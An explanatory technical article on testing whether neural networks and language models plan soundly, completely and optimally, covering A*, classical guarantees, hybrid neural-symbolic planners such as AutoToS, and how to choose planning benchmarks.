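# Evaluating whether neural models learn sound and reliable search and planning

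## Search problems, search algorithms and what their guarantees mean

Planning, in artificial intelligence, is the problem of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a desired one, such as a route through a maze or the moves that solve a sliding-tile puzzle. Search algorithms do this by exploring, step by step, the situations that actions can lead to. Proofs of what an algorithm guarantees are normal in the field. For example, the inventors of A* (read "A star"), the best-known search algorithm, published it in 1968 with a proof that it always finds an optimal route under stated conditions.

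Neural networks now do some of the same work. Researchers train them on solved planning problems, or give a large language model the description of a new problem and ask for a plan. In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to write out the steps of an A\* search and then the plan. Such a network comes with no proof that its plans are correct, that it will find a plan when one exists, or that its search will end. It may still do all three, but finding out requires testing, and the tests need an exact definition of a planning problem and of the guarantees that classical algorithms provide.

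### The planning task

A classical planning task is a tuple ⟨S, s₀, G, A, γ, c⟩. *Position* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition except for two letters, and calls on researchers in language-model planning to adopt the standards of the older planning field.

- S is a finite set of states.
- s₀ is the start state, a member of S.
- G is the set of goal states, a subset of S.
- A is the set of actions, and A(s) is the subset applicable in state s.
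- γ is the transition function: γ(s, a) is the one state that results from applying action a in state s.
- c gives each action a cost, which is never negative.

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from s₀ to a state in G, with each action applicable in the state where it is taken. The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions. "Classical" refers to the tuple's simplifying assumptions that the planner knows the start state and that every action has exactly one outcome.

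Lehnert and colleagues illustrate their method with a maze of three by three cells. Each cell has coordinates (x, y).

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 2 | start | wall | wall |
| y = 1 | free | free | free |
| y = 0 | free | goal | wall |

The states are the six cells without a wall. The start state is (0,2), and the only goal state is (1,0). The actions are the four moves that change x or y by one. A move is applicable if it ends in one of the six cells, and every move costs 1.

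For anything much larger than this, nobody writes out the states one by one. Planning researchers describe them indirectly in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from a planning competition in 1998. The original manual, *PDDL* (1998), gives its purpose as expressing the "physics" of a domain, which is to say what the actions do and not how to solve anything. A PDDL task comes in two parts. The domain fixes the kinds of objects, the kinds of facts that can hold, and the actions, each with preconditions and effects. The instance (PDDL's own word is "problem") adds the particular objects, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal. A domain for mazes needs a single action:

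```
(:action move
  :parameters (?from ?to - cell)
  :precondition (and (at ?from) (adjacent ?from ?to) (free ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?to) (not (at ?from))))
```

The instance then specifies nine cells, which of them are adjacent, which are free, and which are the start and the goal. A different maze is another instance of the same domain.

A state is a set of facts, so n facts can describe up to 2ⁿ states, and a page of PDDL can describe a state space too large for any computer to store. Planning from such compact descriptions is PSPACE-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Individual domains can be far easier. In Blocksworld, where the task is to restack blocks into given towers, Katz and colleagues point out that putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up always works.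 This solves the satisficing version of the problem, in which any valid plan will do. Finding an optimal plan in the same domain is NP-complete.

### Open and closed lists

Breadth-first search, greedy best-first search and A* share one loop, which *On the Completeness of Best-First Search Variants That Use Random Exploration* (Valenzano and Xie, 2016) sets out as a general framework. The loop keeps an open list of states that the search has found but not yet expanded, and a closed list of states that it has expanded.

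1. Put the start state on the open list.
2. If the open list is empty, stop and report that no plan exists.
3. Otherwise take one state off the open list. If it is a goal state, trace the path back to the start and return it as the plan.
4. If it is not, expand it: generate all its successors, and record for each the state it came from and g, the cost of the cheapest path to it so far. A new state goes on the open list. For a state already on either list, keep the cheaper of the two paths. If the cheaper path is the new one and the state was closed, put it back on the open list; this is called reopening.
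5. Put the expanded state on the closed list and return to step 2.

The check in step 4 for states already on a list is duplicate detection. What separates the algorithms is the choice in step 3. Breadth-first search takes the state that has waited longest, so it works outward from the start in layers. Greedy best-first search uses a heuristic h, a function that estimates the remaining cost from a state to the goal, and takes the state with the smallest h. A* takes the state with the smallest

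f = g + h,

the cost so far plus the estimated cost still to come.

*B12. State-Space Search* (Helmert, 2025), a University of Basel lecture, shows what the extra term does with the standard example of finding a route from Arad to Bucharest on a road map of Romania. At Sibiu, greedy best-first search takes the road to Fagaras because its estimate (176) is lower than Rimnicu Vilcea's (193), and it reaches Bucharest by a route of length 450. A* also finds this route and puts Bucharest on the open list with f = 450. But Pitesti is still open with f = 417, so A* expands it first and finds a route to Bucharest of length 418.

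### A* on the maze

Lehnert and colleagues use the Manhattan distance as the heuristic for their mazes. This is the difference in x plus the difference in y between a cell and the goal, ignoring walls. At the start cell (0,2), it is 1 + 2 = 3. The whole search takes four steps.

| Step | State taken | g + h = f | New states, with g + h = f | Open list afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,2) | 0 + 3 = 3 | (0,1): 1 + 2 = 3 | (0,1) |
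| 2 | (0,1) | 1 + 2 = 3 | (0,0): 2 + 1 = 3; (1,1): 2 + 1 = 3 | (0,0), (1,1) |
| 3 | (0,0) | 2 + 1 = 3 | (1,0): 3 + 0 = 3 | (1,1), (1,0) |
| 4 | (1,0) | 3 + 0 = 3 | none: this is the goal | (1,1) |

The plan runs (0,2), (0,1), (0,0), (1,0) and costs 3. After step 2, (0,0) and (1,1) have the same g and h, so A* could have expanded (1,1) instead and found a different plan of the same cost. After step 3, the goal ties with (1,1) at f = 3, and A* picks the goal by the usual rule of preferring the lower h. The cell (2,1) never appears, because only expanding (1,1) would have generated it.

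The training data of Lehnert and colleagues record exactly this run, in a form called a trace. A "create" line marks each state that enters the open list, and a "close" line marks each state that moves to the closed list. Each line gives the state's coordinates and its g and h values. For the maze, there are five create lines and four close lines, followed by the four cells of the plan.

Breadth-first search may stop as soon as it generates a goal state, whereas A* has to wait until it takes the goal off the open list. Holte (2010), in *Common Misconceptions Concerning Heuristic Search*, uses this difference to correct the textbook remark that A* with h = 0 everywhere and equal action costs is breadth-first search. On the maze, breadth-first search stops after three expansions, when it generates the goal, (1,0). A* with h = 0 must also expand (1,1), because its f of 2 is lower than the goal's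 3.

### Soundness and completeness

A planner is **sound** if every plan it returns is valid. The loop above is sound if the successor function and the goal test are correct, because it traces a path back only from a goal state, and every link in that path came from an applicable action. A program that implements the loop may still contain bugs, and Katz and colleagues recommend checking its plans with a separate validator.

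A planner is **complete** if it finds a plan whenever one exists. *B5. State-Space Search* (Helmert, 2025) calls this property semi-completeness and reserves "complete" for algorithms that also terminate when there is no plan. The weaker sense is the common one in planning. The maze shows what the stronger sense adds if (0,0) and (1,1) are also walled off. A* expands (0,2) and finds (0,1), then expands (0,1), whose only free neighbour, (0,2), is already closed. The open list is empty after these two expansions, so the search reports that no plan exists.

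That report proves that no plan exists. Suppose there were a plan. The start is closed and the goal is not, so the plan must contain a first state that is not closed. The state just before it is closed, so the search has expanded it and put all its successors on the open or closed list. The first unclosed state must therefore be on the open list, which contradicts the fact that the open list is empty. Without duplicate detection, the same search would step back and forth between (0,2) and (0,1) forever. It would still have found a plan in the original maze if it searched in breadth-first order, so it is only semi-complete in Helmert's sense.

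Valenzano and Xie note that every algorithm of the open-and-closed-list family is complete on a finite graph, whatever rule it uses to pick the next state, because there are only finitely many paths to exhaust. Practical versions discard any state whose heuristic value is infinite, treating it as a dead end, so their completeness also depends on the heuristic. Helmert (2026), in *B11. State-Space Search*, therefore asks for a safe heuristic, one that never marks a state as a dead end when the goal is reachable from it. Completeness also doesn't limit the time or memory a search may need. Valenzano and Xie describe a graph in which a misleading heuristic leads greedy best-first search into a useless subtree that it must exhaust before it tries the right branch. This takes 1,024 expansions if the subtree is 10 levels deep and about a million if it is 20 levels deep.

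If the subtree is infinite, the greedy search never leaves it and is therefore incomplete. A* does leave it when every action costs 1, because g grows with depth and f eventually exceeds the value on the right branch. Valenzano and Xie also prove that adding random exploration can give the greedy search a weaker guarantee. If the search picks an open state at random with probability ε and follows the heuristic otherwise, each open state is expanded next with probability at least ε divided by the length of the open list. They call an algorithm with such a lower bound fair, and show that if it is fair to all the states along some plan, the probability of having found a plan tends to 1. This guarantee, probabilistic completeness, holds even on spaces where the completeness argument for finite spaces fails. With ε = 0.5 and an infinite subtree, the probability that the search still hasn't tried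 the right branch is 0.04 after 1,024 expansions and 0.001 after a million.

### Optimality

A planner is **optimal** if every plan it returns has the lowest possible cost. A* is optimal if its heuristic is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates the remaining cost. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968) proved this in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, including for infinite graphs where every action costs at least some fixed positive amount.

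The core of their proof is as follows. Let C be the cost of a lowest-cost plan. Until A* stops, the open list always contains a state on such a plan with its correct g, by much the same argument as for the empty open list. Since h does not overestimate, this state's f is at most C. A goal state reached by a higher-cost path has an f greater than C, so A* will not select it while the other state is on the open list.

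The Manhattan distance is admissible in the maze because walls can only make a route longer. It is also consistent, a stronger property: for any two states s and t,

h(s) ≤ cost(s, t) + h(t),

where cost(s, t) is the cost of a cheapest path from s to t. In other words, h never drops by more than the cost of the move. Consistency matters to an A* that never reopens closed states. A graph of Holte's, here without a side branch, makes the reason plain. The cheapest route goes from the start through A and B to the goal and costs 1 + 1 + 99 = 101. A detour reaches B through C at a cost of 9 + 9. The estimates are h(A) = 99, h(B) = 0 and h(C) = 11, none of them too high, but between A and B the estimate falls by 99 on a move that costs 1. A* expands C first (f = 20), then B (f = 18), and closes B with g = 18. Only then does it reach A (f = 100) and learn that B can be had for 2. With reopening,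 A* corrects the entry and returns the plan of cost 101. Without it, the answer is 117.

An admissible heuristic is therefore enough to guarantee an optimal solution if A* reopens states, but the heuristic must also be consistent if A* does not reopen them. Holte reports that reopening can, in the worst case, make the number of expansions grow exponentially with the number of distinct states expanded.

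### Systematicity

Two definitions of **systematicity** are in use. *A Domain-Independent Algorithm for Plan Adaptation* (Hanks and Weld) defines a planner as systematic if it never considers the same candidate more than once, where the candidates are unfinished plans, not states. *Searching for Feasible Plans* (LaValle, 2020) defines a search as systematic if it visits every reachable state when the graph is finite, and does so in the limit when the graph is infinite.

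A search can have either property without the other. LaValle's example is a search that moves in only one direction across an infinite tiled floor, repeating no tile but missing almost all of them. On the original maze, breadth-first search without a closed list would reach every cell but keep returning to them. In the full sense, a systematic search eventually reaches every reachable state unless it finds a plan first, and it searches a state again only when it has a reason to. Finding a better path to a closed state is such a reason, so reopening that state is not a fault. Leaving cell (2,1) unvisited in the run above is not a fault either, because A* already had its plan by then.

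### All instances, or a sample of them

Each of these guarantees applies to every task that meets its conditions. The proof that A* is optimal, for example, isn't limited to a particular set of mazes. But it applies only to the algorithm as specified. In his lecture on A*, Helmert lists three common programming errors: leaving out reopening when the heuristic is not consistent, testing for duplicates too early, and testing for the goal too early. All three destroy optimality, and he warns that they "can remain undetected for a long time".

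An A* program that stops as soon as it generates the goal is faulty, but with the Manhattan distance it returns a cheapest plan on every maze where each move costs 1. When it expands a cell next to the goal, that cell has f of at most C, the cost of a cheapest plan, and h of at least 1, so the path to the goal through it costs at most C. The program would therefore get a perfect score on a million mazes, yet on the map of Romania it would return a plan costing 450 when the cheapest costs 418.

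A neural network comes with no specification, so we can judge it only by its score. The network of Lehnert and colleagues optimally solved 93.7 per cent of unseen puzzles in Sokoban, a game in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked places. Katz and colleagues cite that paper when they call it "meaningless" to measure how often a planner without a guarantee happens to be optimal. That seems too harsh, because the figure is a fair estimate of how the network will do on further puzzles from the same generator, and some users need nothing else. But a single failure is enough to refute the claim that the network solves every puzzle optimally, and here there were many. Even a score of 100 per cent would not have proved that claim, and how strongly it supported the claim would have depended on how many puzzles the test contained and how they were chosen.

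## Which part of the system is neural, and which guarantees survive

Many planning systems use a neural network for one part and ordinary code for the rest. The classical proofs still apply to such a system if they don't rely on the part the network supplies, so an evaluation should first identify that part. Five arrangements are common.

| Where the network is | Soundness | Completeness on a finite space | Optimality |
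|---|---|---|---|
| It computes the heuristic in a classical search | kept | kept, if the search never discards a state because of it | lost in A*, unless the heuristic is admissible |
| It acts alone, as a policy | kept, if other code checks actions and goal | lost | lost |
| It proposes or prunes successors | survives pruning, but not invented successors | lost | lost |
| It writes out its own search and plan | lost | lost | lost |
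| It writes code for the search | depends on the code | depends on the code | depends on the code |

"Lost" means that the proof no longer goes through. A system can lose a guarantee and still solve every task that anyone gives it.

### A learned heuristic inside a classical search

Suppose a network computes the heuristic h in greedy best-first search with a closed list. The successor function and the goal test are still ordinary code, so the search remains sound whatever values the network produces. It also remains complete on a finite space, because the proof from the empty open list does not use h. The network affects only the order in which the search expands states, although a bad order can lead it to expand nearly all of them.

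An invalid plan from such a system therefore points to a bug in the surrounding code. To assess the network, an evaluator has to look at coverage and the number of expansions.

Completeness here requires the heuristic to return a value for every state without crashing and to be safe, meaning that it never makes the search discard a solvable state by giving it an infinite value. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, had language models write heuristics as Python functions and reminded them in the prompt that the value must be finite for solvable states. Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, put similar functions inside a wrapper that replaces infinity with a large constant. Only the wrapper guarantees safety, because a model given the reminder can still write a heuristic that returns infinity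 for a solvable state.

Optimality is easier to lose. For example, a graph might have a start S, a goal G and two states, A and B, between them. The edges S–A, A–G and S–B each have weight 1, and B–G has weight 2. A network might give h(A) = 10 and h(B) = h(G) = 0.

1. A* expands S. A goes on the open list with f = 1 + 10 = 11, and B with f = 1 + 0 = 1.
2. A* expands B and reaches G with g = 3, so G goes on the open list with f = 3.
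3. A* takes G, because 3 is less than 11, and returns S–B–G at a cost of 3.

The route S–A–G costs only 2. The optimality proof requires an open state on a cheapest plan to have f no greater than C, that plan's cost. Here the open state on the cheapest plan is A, but the network has raised its f to 11.

Smaller overestimates can be harmless. The true remaining cost from A is 1, and if h(A) were 1.5, A* would still expand A before taking G and find the cheaper route. More generally, suppose h is 0 at goal states and never exceeds the true remaining cost by more than δ. Then some open state on a cheapest plan, whose cost is C, always has f of at most C + δ, so an A* that reopens closed states returns a plan costing no more than C + δ. But δ depends on the largest overestimate over all states, and a small average error on a test set doesn't limit that.

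*Learning Admissible Heuristics via Cost Partitioning* (Barral, Cappart and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by limiting what the network does. The method starts from abstractions, simplified versions of a task that keep only one or two of its state variables. An optimal plan in an abstraction never costs more than one in the full task, so each abstraction yields an admissible heuristic. Adding several of these heuristics would give a better estimate, but the sum may count the same action more than once and so overestimate the cost. Planners avoid this by first dividing each action's cost among the abstractions.

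The network only chooses how to divide each action's cost. Its last layer, a softmax, turns any scores into positive fractions that sum to 1, so the shares of an action always add up to its true cost and the heuristic is admissible even if training went badly. Because the network picks a new division in each state, the heuristic need not be consistent, and A* has to reopen closed states. The method is also slow. With 30 minutes per task, the best versions solved 137 of 348 competition tasks, while two classical methods that divide the costs by quick rules of thumb solved 198 and 285.

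Most learned heuristics have no such constraint. In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner, 2026), a graph neural network scores the actions available in a state. Weighted A* uses these scores to guide its search, with double weight on the heuristic (f = g + 2h). The search makes the system complete, and the PDDL description makes it sound by determining the successors and the goal. Optimality is not guaranteed, because both the doubled weight and the unconstrained estimates can lead to a costlier plan.

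A guarantee of completeness may be of little use when the search budget is limited. On the 24-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle on a five-by-five board with about 7.8 × 10²⁴ reachable states, the system solved none of 1,000 instances, with a limit of 100,000 expansions or five hours for each. The search had never reached a goal during training either, so the network had learnt nothing that could guide the search.

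### A policy that acts alone

The same network also works without search, as a policy that takes the best-scoring action in each state and never backtracks. Its plans remain valid if ordinary code offers it only applicable actions and reports success only in a goal state. But because it follows a single path, the policy can fail on solvable problems. In Sokoban, one push can trap a box in a corner permanently, and where actions are reversible, the policy may cycle through the same states. It has no open list to exhaust, so its failure doesn't show whether a plan exists.

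Aichmüller and colleagues ran their network both ways, on puzzles of fixed size and on the much larger instances of a 2023 planning competition.

| Test set | Policy alone | Same network in weighted A* |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban puzzles, 10 × 10, four boxes | 68.1% | 100% |
| The Witness, a path-drawing puzzle | 66.7% | 100% |
| Competition Sokoban | 14% | 32% |
| Competition Floortile | 20% | 28% |
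| Competition Blocksworld | 100% | 79% |
| Competition Spanner | 100% | 27% |

On the puzzles, adding the search closes the gap entirely. On competition Blocksworld and Spanner, the policy does better than the complete algorithm, which was limited to 10,000 expansions or one hour. The paper attributes this partly to the number of applicable actions in the competition instances, which can be too many for a search to handle (one instance has over 46 million in its start state). The paper's other explanation is that the network is better at ranking the actions within one state than at comparing states far apart, and a policy needs only the ranking.

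Names can mislead about which arrangement a system uses. *Large Language Models as Common-Sense Heuristics* (Borro, Riddle and colleagues, 2025) describes the language model GPT-4o mini as a heuristic for hill-climbing search, but the model acts as a policy. It picks a simulated household agent's next action from a list of applicable actions, and the program remembers only the current state. Guided by a rough plan that the model had also written, the system completed 69 per cent of its attempts at ten tasks such as microwaving salmon. Its action sequences were executable even when they failed the task. A valid plan must also reach the goal, which the simulator checked.

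### A network that proposes or prunes successors

Pruning only removes actions, so any plan the search finds is still valid. But pruning can make the search incomplete, as the maze from the previous section shows. If a network prunes the move from (0,2) to (0,1), the open list is empty after one expansion and A* reports that no plan exists. If it prunes only the move from (0,1) to (0,0), A* still finds the other plan of cost 3, through (1,1). A network can therefore make many pruning errors before anyone notices, and a plan may still exist when the search reports that there is none.

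Invented successors do more damage because they can make A* return an impossible plan. Suppose the network proposes a diagonal step from (0,1) to the goal, (1,0). The goal goes on the open list with f = 2, while every legal alternative has f = 3, so A* selects the goal next and returns a plan containing the illegal step. A search for short plans will tend to select such errors because an invented shortcut looks shorter than any real route.

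Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method for language models, is neither sound nor complete. Sharon, in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, describes it as a classical search in which the language model is both the successor function and the heuristic. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024), in *Thought of Search*, reviewed this and other methods of planning with language models and found none of them complete. Tree of Thoughts is unsound because it relies on the model to propose successors. It would be incomplete even with a perfect model, because it limits the search depth, the number of successors per state and the number of states it keeps.

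The last of these limits turns a heuristic into a pruning rule. In the 24 Game, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. *How Far are LLMs from Real Search* (2025) includes two examples of a language model scoring the states that can follow a set of numbers. The model ranks them well for 4, 5, 6 and 10, but for 4, 6, 6 and 9 it gives high scores to states that cannot reach 24. This mistake makes a search that keeps every state expand a few extra states, but a search that keeps only a handful can discard the only state that leads to a solution.

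Katz and colleagues also estimated how much of the state space such methods explore, assuming the same modest limits for each. Reasoning via Planning, another method in which the model generates the successors, would call the model about 245,000 times on a set of 1,362 puzzles from the 24 Game, yet visit at most 3.3 per cent of the states. On Blocksworld, it would make 388 per cent as many visits as there are states, so it would revisit states repeatedly.

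### A model that writes out its own search

The maze solver of Lehnert and colleagues belongs here, as does *Algorithm of Thoughts* (Sel, Al-Tawaha and colleagues, 2023), which prompts a language model with worked examples of a search and has it write out its own. The text may contain what look like open and closed lists, but no program maintains them, so every premise of the classical proofs depends on what the model writes. The search is no longer sound if the model writes an illegal successor, and no longer complete if a waiting state drops out of the text and never returns.

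*Algorithm of Thoughts* records an error in the 24 Game in which the model finds a solution but keeps searching without reporting it. A correct implementation of the classical loop could not make this error. Even if every arithmetic step is right, the user gets no answer. A separate program that checks the final plan can restore soundness by rejecting bad answers, but it cannot supply a plan that the model never reported.

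### A model that writes code for the search

Katz and colleagues propose using the language model only before the search begins. A person asks GPT-4 for two Python functions, one that lists the successors of a state and one that tests for the goal, and points out mistakes until both seem right. An ordinary breadth-first or depth-first search then uses the functions on every instance of the domain, without calling the model again. On 502 small Blocksworld instances, the fastest of five versions took 0.56 seconds in total. Katz and colleagues estimate that calling GPT-4 at every step of the same search would have taken about 14 days and cost over $1,000.

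For the 24 Game, GPT-4 needed an average of 1.2 exchanges to produce the successor function and one to produce the goal test. In each of five repetitions, the search solved 1,361 of the 1,362 puzzles and reported that the remaining one had no solution. The method solved every instance in the other three domains. Katz and colleagues note that even these perfect scores do not prove the functions correct.

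Cao, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Thought of Search*, replace the person in this exchange with unit tests, which are small checks of the code on inputs with a known answer. Their version, AutoToS, rests on exact definitions of what the two functions have to do:

- The goal test is sound if it returns "false" for every state outside G, and complete if it returns "true" for every state in G.
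- The successor function is sound if succ(s) ⊆ {(a, γ(s, a)) : a ∈ A(s)} for every state s, so that it lists only real transitions.
- It is complete if succ(s) ⊇ {(a, γ(s, a)) : a ∈ A(s)}, so that it leaves none out.

If both functions are sound, any plan the search returns is valid. If both are also complete, a report that no plan exists is correct too.

AutoToS then takes four steps, with at most ten calls to the model for each function.

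1. It asks the model for the two functions.
2. It runs the goal test on states with a known answer. After a failure, it shows the model the state in question and asks for an explanation and a new version.
3. It runs a breadth-first or depth-first search with both functions on a few example instances, to look for unsound behaviour. The search stops any function call that lasts longer than a second and checks that the successor function does not alter its input. It can also apply a partial soundness test, a quick check that catches some impossible transitions. If the search stops at a state that is not a goal, AutoToS goes back to step 2.
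4. Optionally, it compares the output of the successor function with known successors, gives the model any that are missing, and returns to step 3 with the new version.

For the 24 Game, the goal test has to accept [24] and reject [], [3], [24, 1], [1, 6, 4] and [1, 1, 4, 6]. The case [24, 1] matters because a test that only checks whether 24 is present would stop one operation too early. The partial soundness test requires each successor to contain exactly one number fewer than its parent. This catches steps that do two operations at once, such as going from [1, 1, 4, 6] to [6, 5]. To test completeness, the authors list all successors of the start state in ten puzzles. They also give a smaller example, in which the successors of [6, 4] must include [24], [2] and [−2].

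Katz and colleagues' successor function in *Thought of Search* would fail that last requirement. It always subtracts the smaller number from the larger, so it never produces −2 and is incomplete by the definition. But it loses no solutions in the 24 Game. Whatever the signs of two numbers, the absolute value of their sum or difference is either the sum or the positive difference of their absolute values, and the function generates both.

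The printed goal test, by contrast, passes all six checks but can reject a correct solution. A computer stores 8/3 only approximately, so the code evaluates 8 / (3 − 8/3), the solution for 3, 3, 8 and 8, as 23.99999999999999. The goal test requires exactly 24, so a search with this code would report that the puzzle has no solution. The one puzzle that Katz and colleagues count as unsolvable is therefore worth rechecking with exact fractions.

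Cao and colleagues tested AutoToS on five domains with five language models, five times each. For breadth-first search, they counted an instance as solved only if the plan was also optimal. The percentages below are average accuracies for GPT-4o with the partial soundness test.

| Domain | Instances | Partial soundness test | First code | After soundness tests | After completeness tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
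| 24 Game | 1,352 | one number fewer than before | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Blocksworld | 502 | as many clear blocks as blocks on the table | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mini crosswords | 20 | at most five new letters, and no more gaps than before | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Sokoban | 11 | worker and boxes all in different places | 76% | 93% | 93% |
| PrOntoQA, logical deduction | 4,000 | exactly one new fact | 100% | 100% | 100% |

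The paper's headline figure of 100 per cent is for the best of five attempts, and 23 of the 25 combinations of model and domain reached it with the partial soundness test. The averages also need careful reading, because each covers only the attempts that reached that step. For GPT-4o mini on Blocksworld, the average rises from 21 per cent after the soundness tests to 83 per cent after the completeness tests. The best attempt scored 83 per cent both times, so the average probably rose because the weak attempts dropped out.

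Removing the partial soundness test from AutoToS lowered accuracy most in Sokoban, where the final average fell from 97 per cent to 0 for GPT-4o mini and from 96 to 20 per cent for DeepSeek-Coder-V2. The largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, instead rose from 73 to 95 per cent without the test, so single figures from five attempts are noisy. The completeness tests also raised accuracy, partly because they catch unsound code. In the 24 Game, for example, some models' code removed both copies of a duplicated number after using only one. This produced wrong states, but the completeness tests caught the fault because the correct states were missing.

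Code can pass its unit tests and still be unsound. In Sokoban, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a function that treated every square that was not a wall as clear, even if a box stood on it. Without the partial soundness test, this code passed every unit test but then scored 0, because it let the worker push boxes into each other. A Blocksworld bug was harder to spot because it had no effect in some instances. Code from several models did not check that the robot's hand was empty before it picked up a block, so a block already in the hand vanished.

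Cao and colleagues accept that passing all the tests does not guarantee soundness or completeness, and they validate every solution separately. Their approach still has an advantage over running a network during the search, because the two functions are short and fixed. A person can read them and try to prove them correct, and a proof would cover every instance of the domain.

### Policies and heuristics written by language models

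A model can also write only the heuristic code and leave a planner to generate successor states. In work by Corrêa and colleagues, a language model wrote 25 candidate heuristic functions for each domain, and the one that performed best on training tasks then guided greedy best-first search on larger tasks. With functions written by DeepSeek R1, the search solved 373 of 720 test tasks, against 243 with a standard general-purpose heuristic in the same planner. Of R1's functions, 8.5 per cent crashed on every training task, but the selection step removes these. Bad heuristic code cannot produce an invalid plan, because the planner still generates the successors. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) applies the same idea to tasks whose rules are written as a Rust program, so soundness there is relative to that program.

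Chen and colleagues compared model-written heuristics with model-written policies. If a policy chooses an inapplicable action, their wrapper replaces it with a random applicable one. A run counts as solved only when it reaches a goal, so every returned plan is valid. They also combined the two in a search that alternates between an ordinary queue ordered by the heuristic and a queue of states suggested by the policy. The combination is complete in finite state spaces because the ordinary queue still covers the whole space. They tested on ten domains with 90 tasks each and allowed 30 minutes per task.

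| Method | Complete | All 900 tasks | Blocksworld | Transport | Rovers | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic in greedy best-first search | yes | 397 | 33 | 55 | 32 | 32 |
| Policy alone | no | 563 | 90 | 90 | 12 | 0 |
| Heuristic and policy in one search | yes | 424 | 36 | 51 | 35 | 34 |
| Policy alone or combined search, whichever did better in training | no | 630 | 90 | 90 | 35 | 34 |
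| LAMA, a classical planner | yes | 557 | 61 | 66 | 67 | 40 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that soundness is important but completeness is not always necessary. Their experiment tests only the claim about completeness, since every method in it is sound. For soundness, they rely on earlier studies in which language models wrote plans directly and did badly on easy tasks. The result on completeness is clear but depends on the domain. The policy solved all 90 tasks in six domains, where the model had evidently found a general method such as the one for Blocksworld, and none in Sokoban or Floortile. The time limit also favours the policy, because a complete search that needs an hour scores the same as one that would never find a plan.

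Coverage also doesn't measure plan quality. The policies sometimes randomly chose actions that undid earlier ones, and on several Transport tasks their plans had up to 100 times the cost of LAMA's.

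## Choosing test problems

A network's score depends on the test set as well as the network. A test of search needs problems that require search and whose solutions were not in the network's training data. Planning researchers have worked on meeting both conditions since 1998, when they held the first International Planning Competition.

### Unseen domains and new instances

Entrants to the competition submit a finished planner before they know the problems. The organisers run every planner on the same hardware, with the same limits on time and memory. According to Katz and colleagues, the organisers write new domains for each competition, often to expose a known weakness of popular methods. In Gripper, for example, a robot carries balls from one room to another. People find this trivial, but the balls are interchangeable, so a forward search can needlessly explore huge numbers of states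 that differ only in which ball is where. The domain led researchers to develop ways of pruning such symmetries.

Organisers fill a domain with instances using a generator, a program that produces random instances of a chosen size. Public generators exist for more than 50 domains. The instances should be hard enough to separate the entrants but not so hard that nobody solves any. For years organisers had to find suitable sizes by hand, but in 2021 Torralba and colleagues built a tool that scales instances automatically. It produces equally large sets for each domain. It also produces separate sets for optimal and satisficing planning, because an instance that is hard to solve optimally may be very easy when any valid plan will do.

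Tests of language models can use the same generators. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 competition, using the competition's size ranges, for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. The solutions to these tasks are very unlikely to be in a model's training data, but the domains may well be, because they come from a competition track that reused old domains such as Blocksworld and Sokoban.

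### Domains that can be solved without search

Blocksworld is a standard test of planning in language models, but a model can solve its tasks without searching. It can put every block on the table and then build the goal stacks. For n blocks this takes at most 4(n − 1) actions, because at most n − 1 blocks have to come down, at most n − 1 have to go back up, and each move takes two actions. A model that follows this rule has to keep track of the blocks, but it never has to compare alternatives or backtrack. Corrêa and colleagues read the reasoning that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote before its answers and found that it often used this rule. The 34 of 45 Blocksworld tasks it solved are therefore good evidence that it can track the blocks accurately over long plans, but weak evidence that it can search.

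Sokoban is a better test problem than Spanner, where plans repeat one pattern of actions. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so in the worst case it is as hard as planning from PDDL in general. Unless P = PSPACE, which almost nobody expects, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every Sokoban instance. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 Spanner tasks but only 15 of 45 in Sokoban. A total over all domains would hide this difference, so results are more informative when reported by domain.

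Complexity results describe the worst case, and a hard domain also contains easy instances. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on Sokoban puzzles with corridors of length 90 to 100, which make the plan longer without adding many decisions. Evaluators can first run a simple rule or a greedy policy on the test set and set aside whatever it solves. The number of states that a classical planner expands on the remaining instances then roughly indicates how much search they need, at least for that planner.

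In some popular planning tests, the order of decisions doesn't matter. Katz and colleagues advise checking for this, because puzzles such as Sudoku can be written as planning tasks but suit a constraint solver better. La Malfa and colleagues make the same point about Google's Natural Plan benchmark, in which a model schedules meetings and trips.

### Faults in the data

Tree of Thoughts took its 24 Game puzzles and mini crosswords from public websites. A model trained on web text may have read the answers, so its score could reflect memorized answers. The 24 Game puzzles are also all the same size, so they cannot show how performance changes with difficulty. Katz and colleagues recommend generating new instances instead. They cite their own tests on generated number puzzles as evidence that overlap with training data can substantially inflate scores.

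Generated instances can still leak from the training set into the test set. Suppose a training instance starts with block A on block B and the goal is to put C on A, while a test instance starts with red on blue and the goal is to put yellow on red. These are the same problem with different names, but a program that compares the text will count them as two. Three blocks have 13 possible arrangements, which give 13 × 12 = 156 pairs of a start and a different goal. Ignoring names leaves only 26 problems, each in 3! = 6 versions. If 80 per cent of the pairs are randomly assigned to training, practically every test problem will have a renamed copy in the training set.

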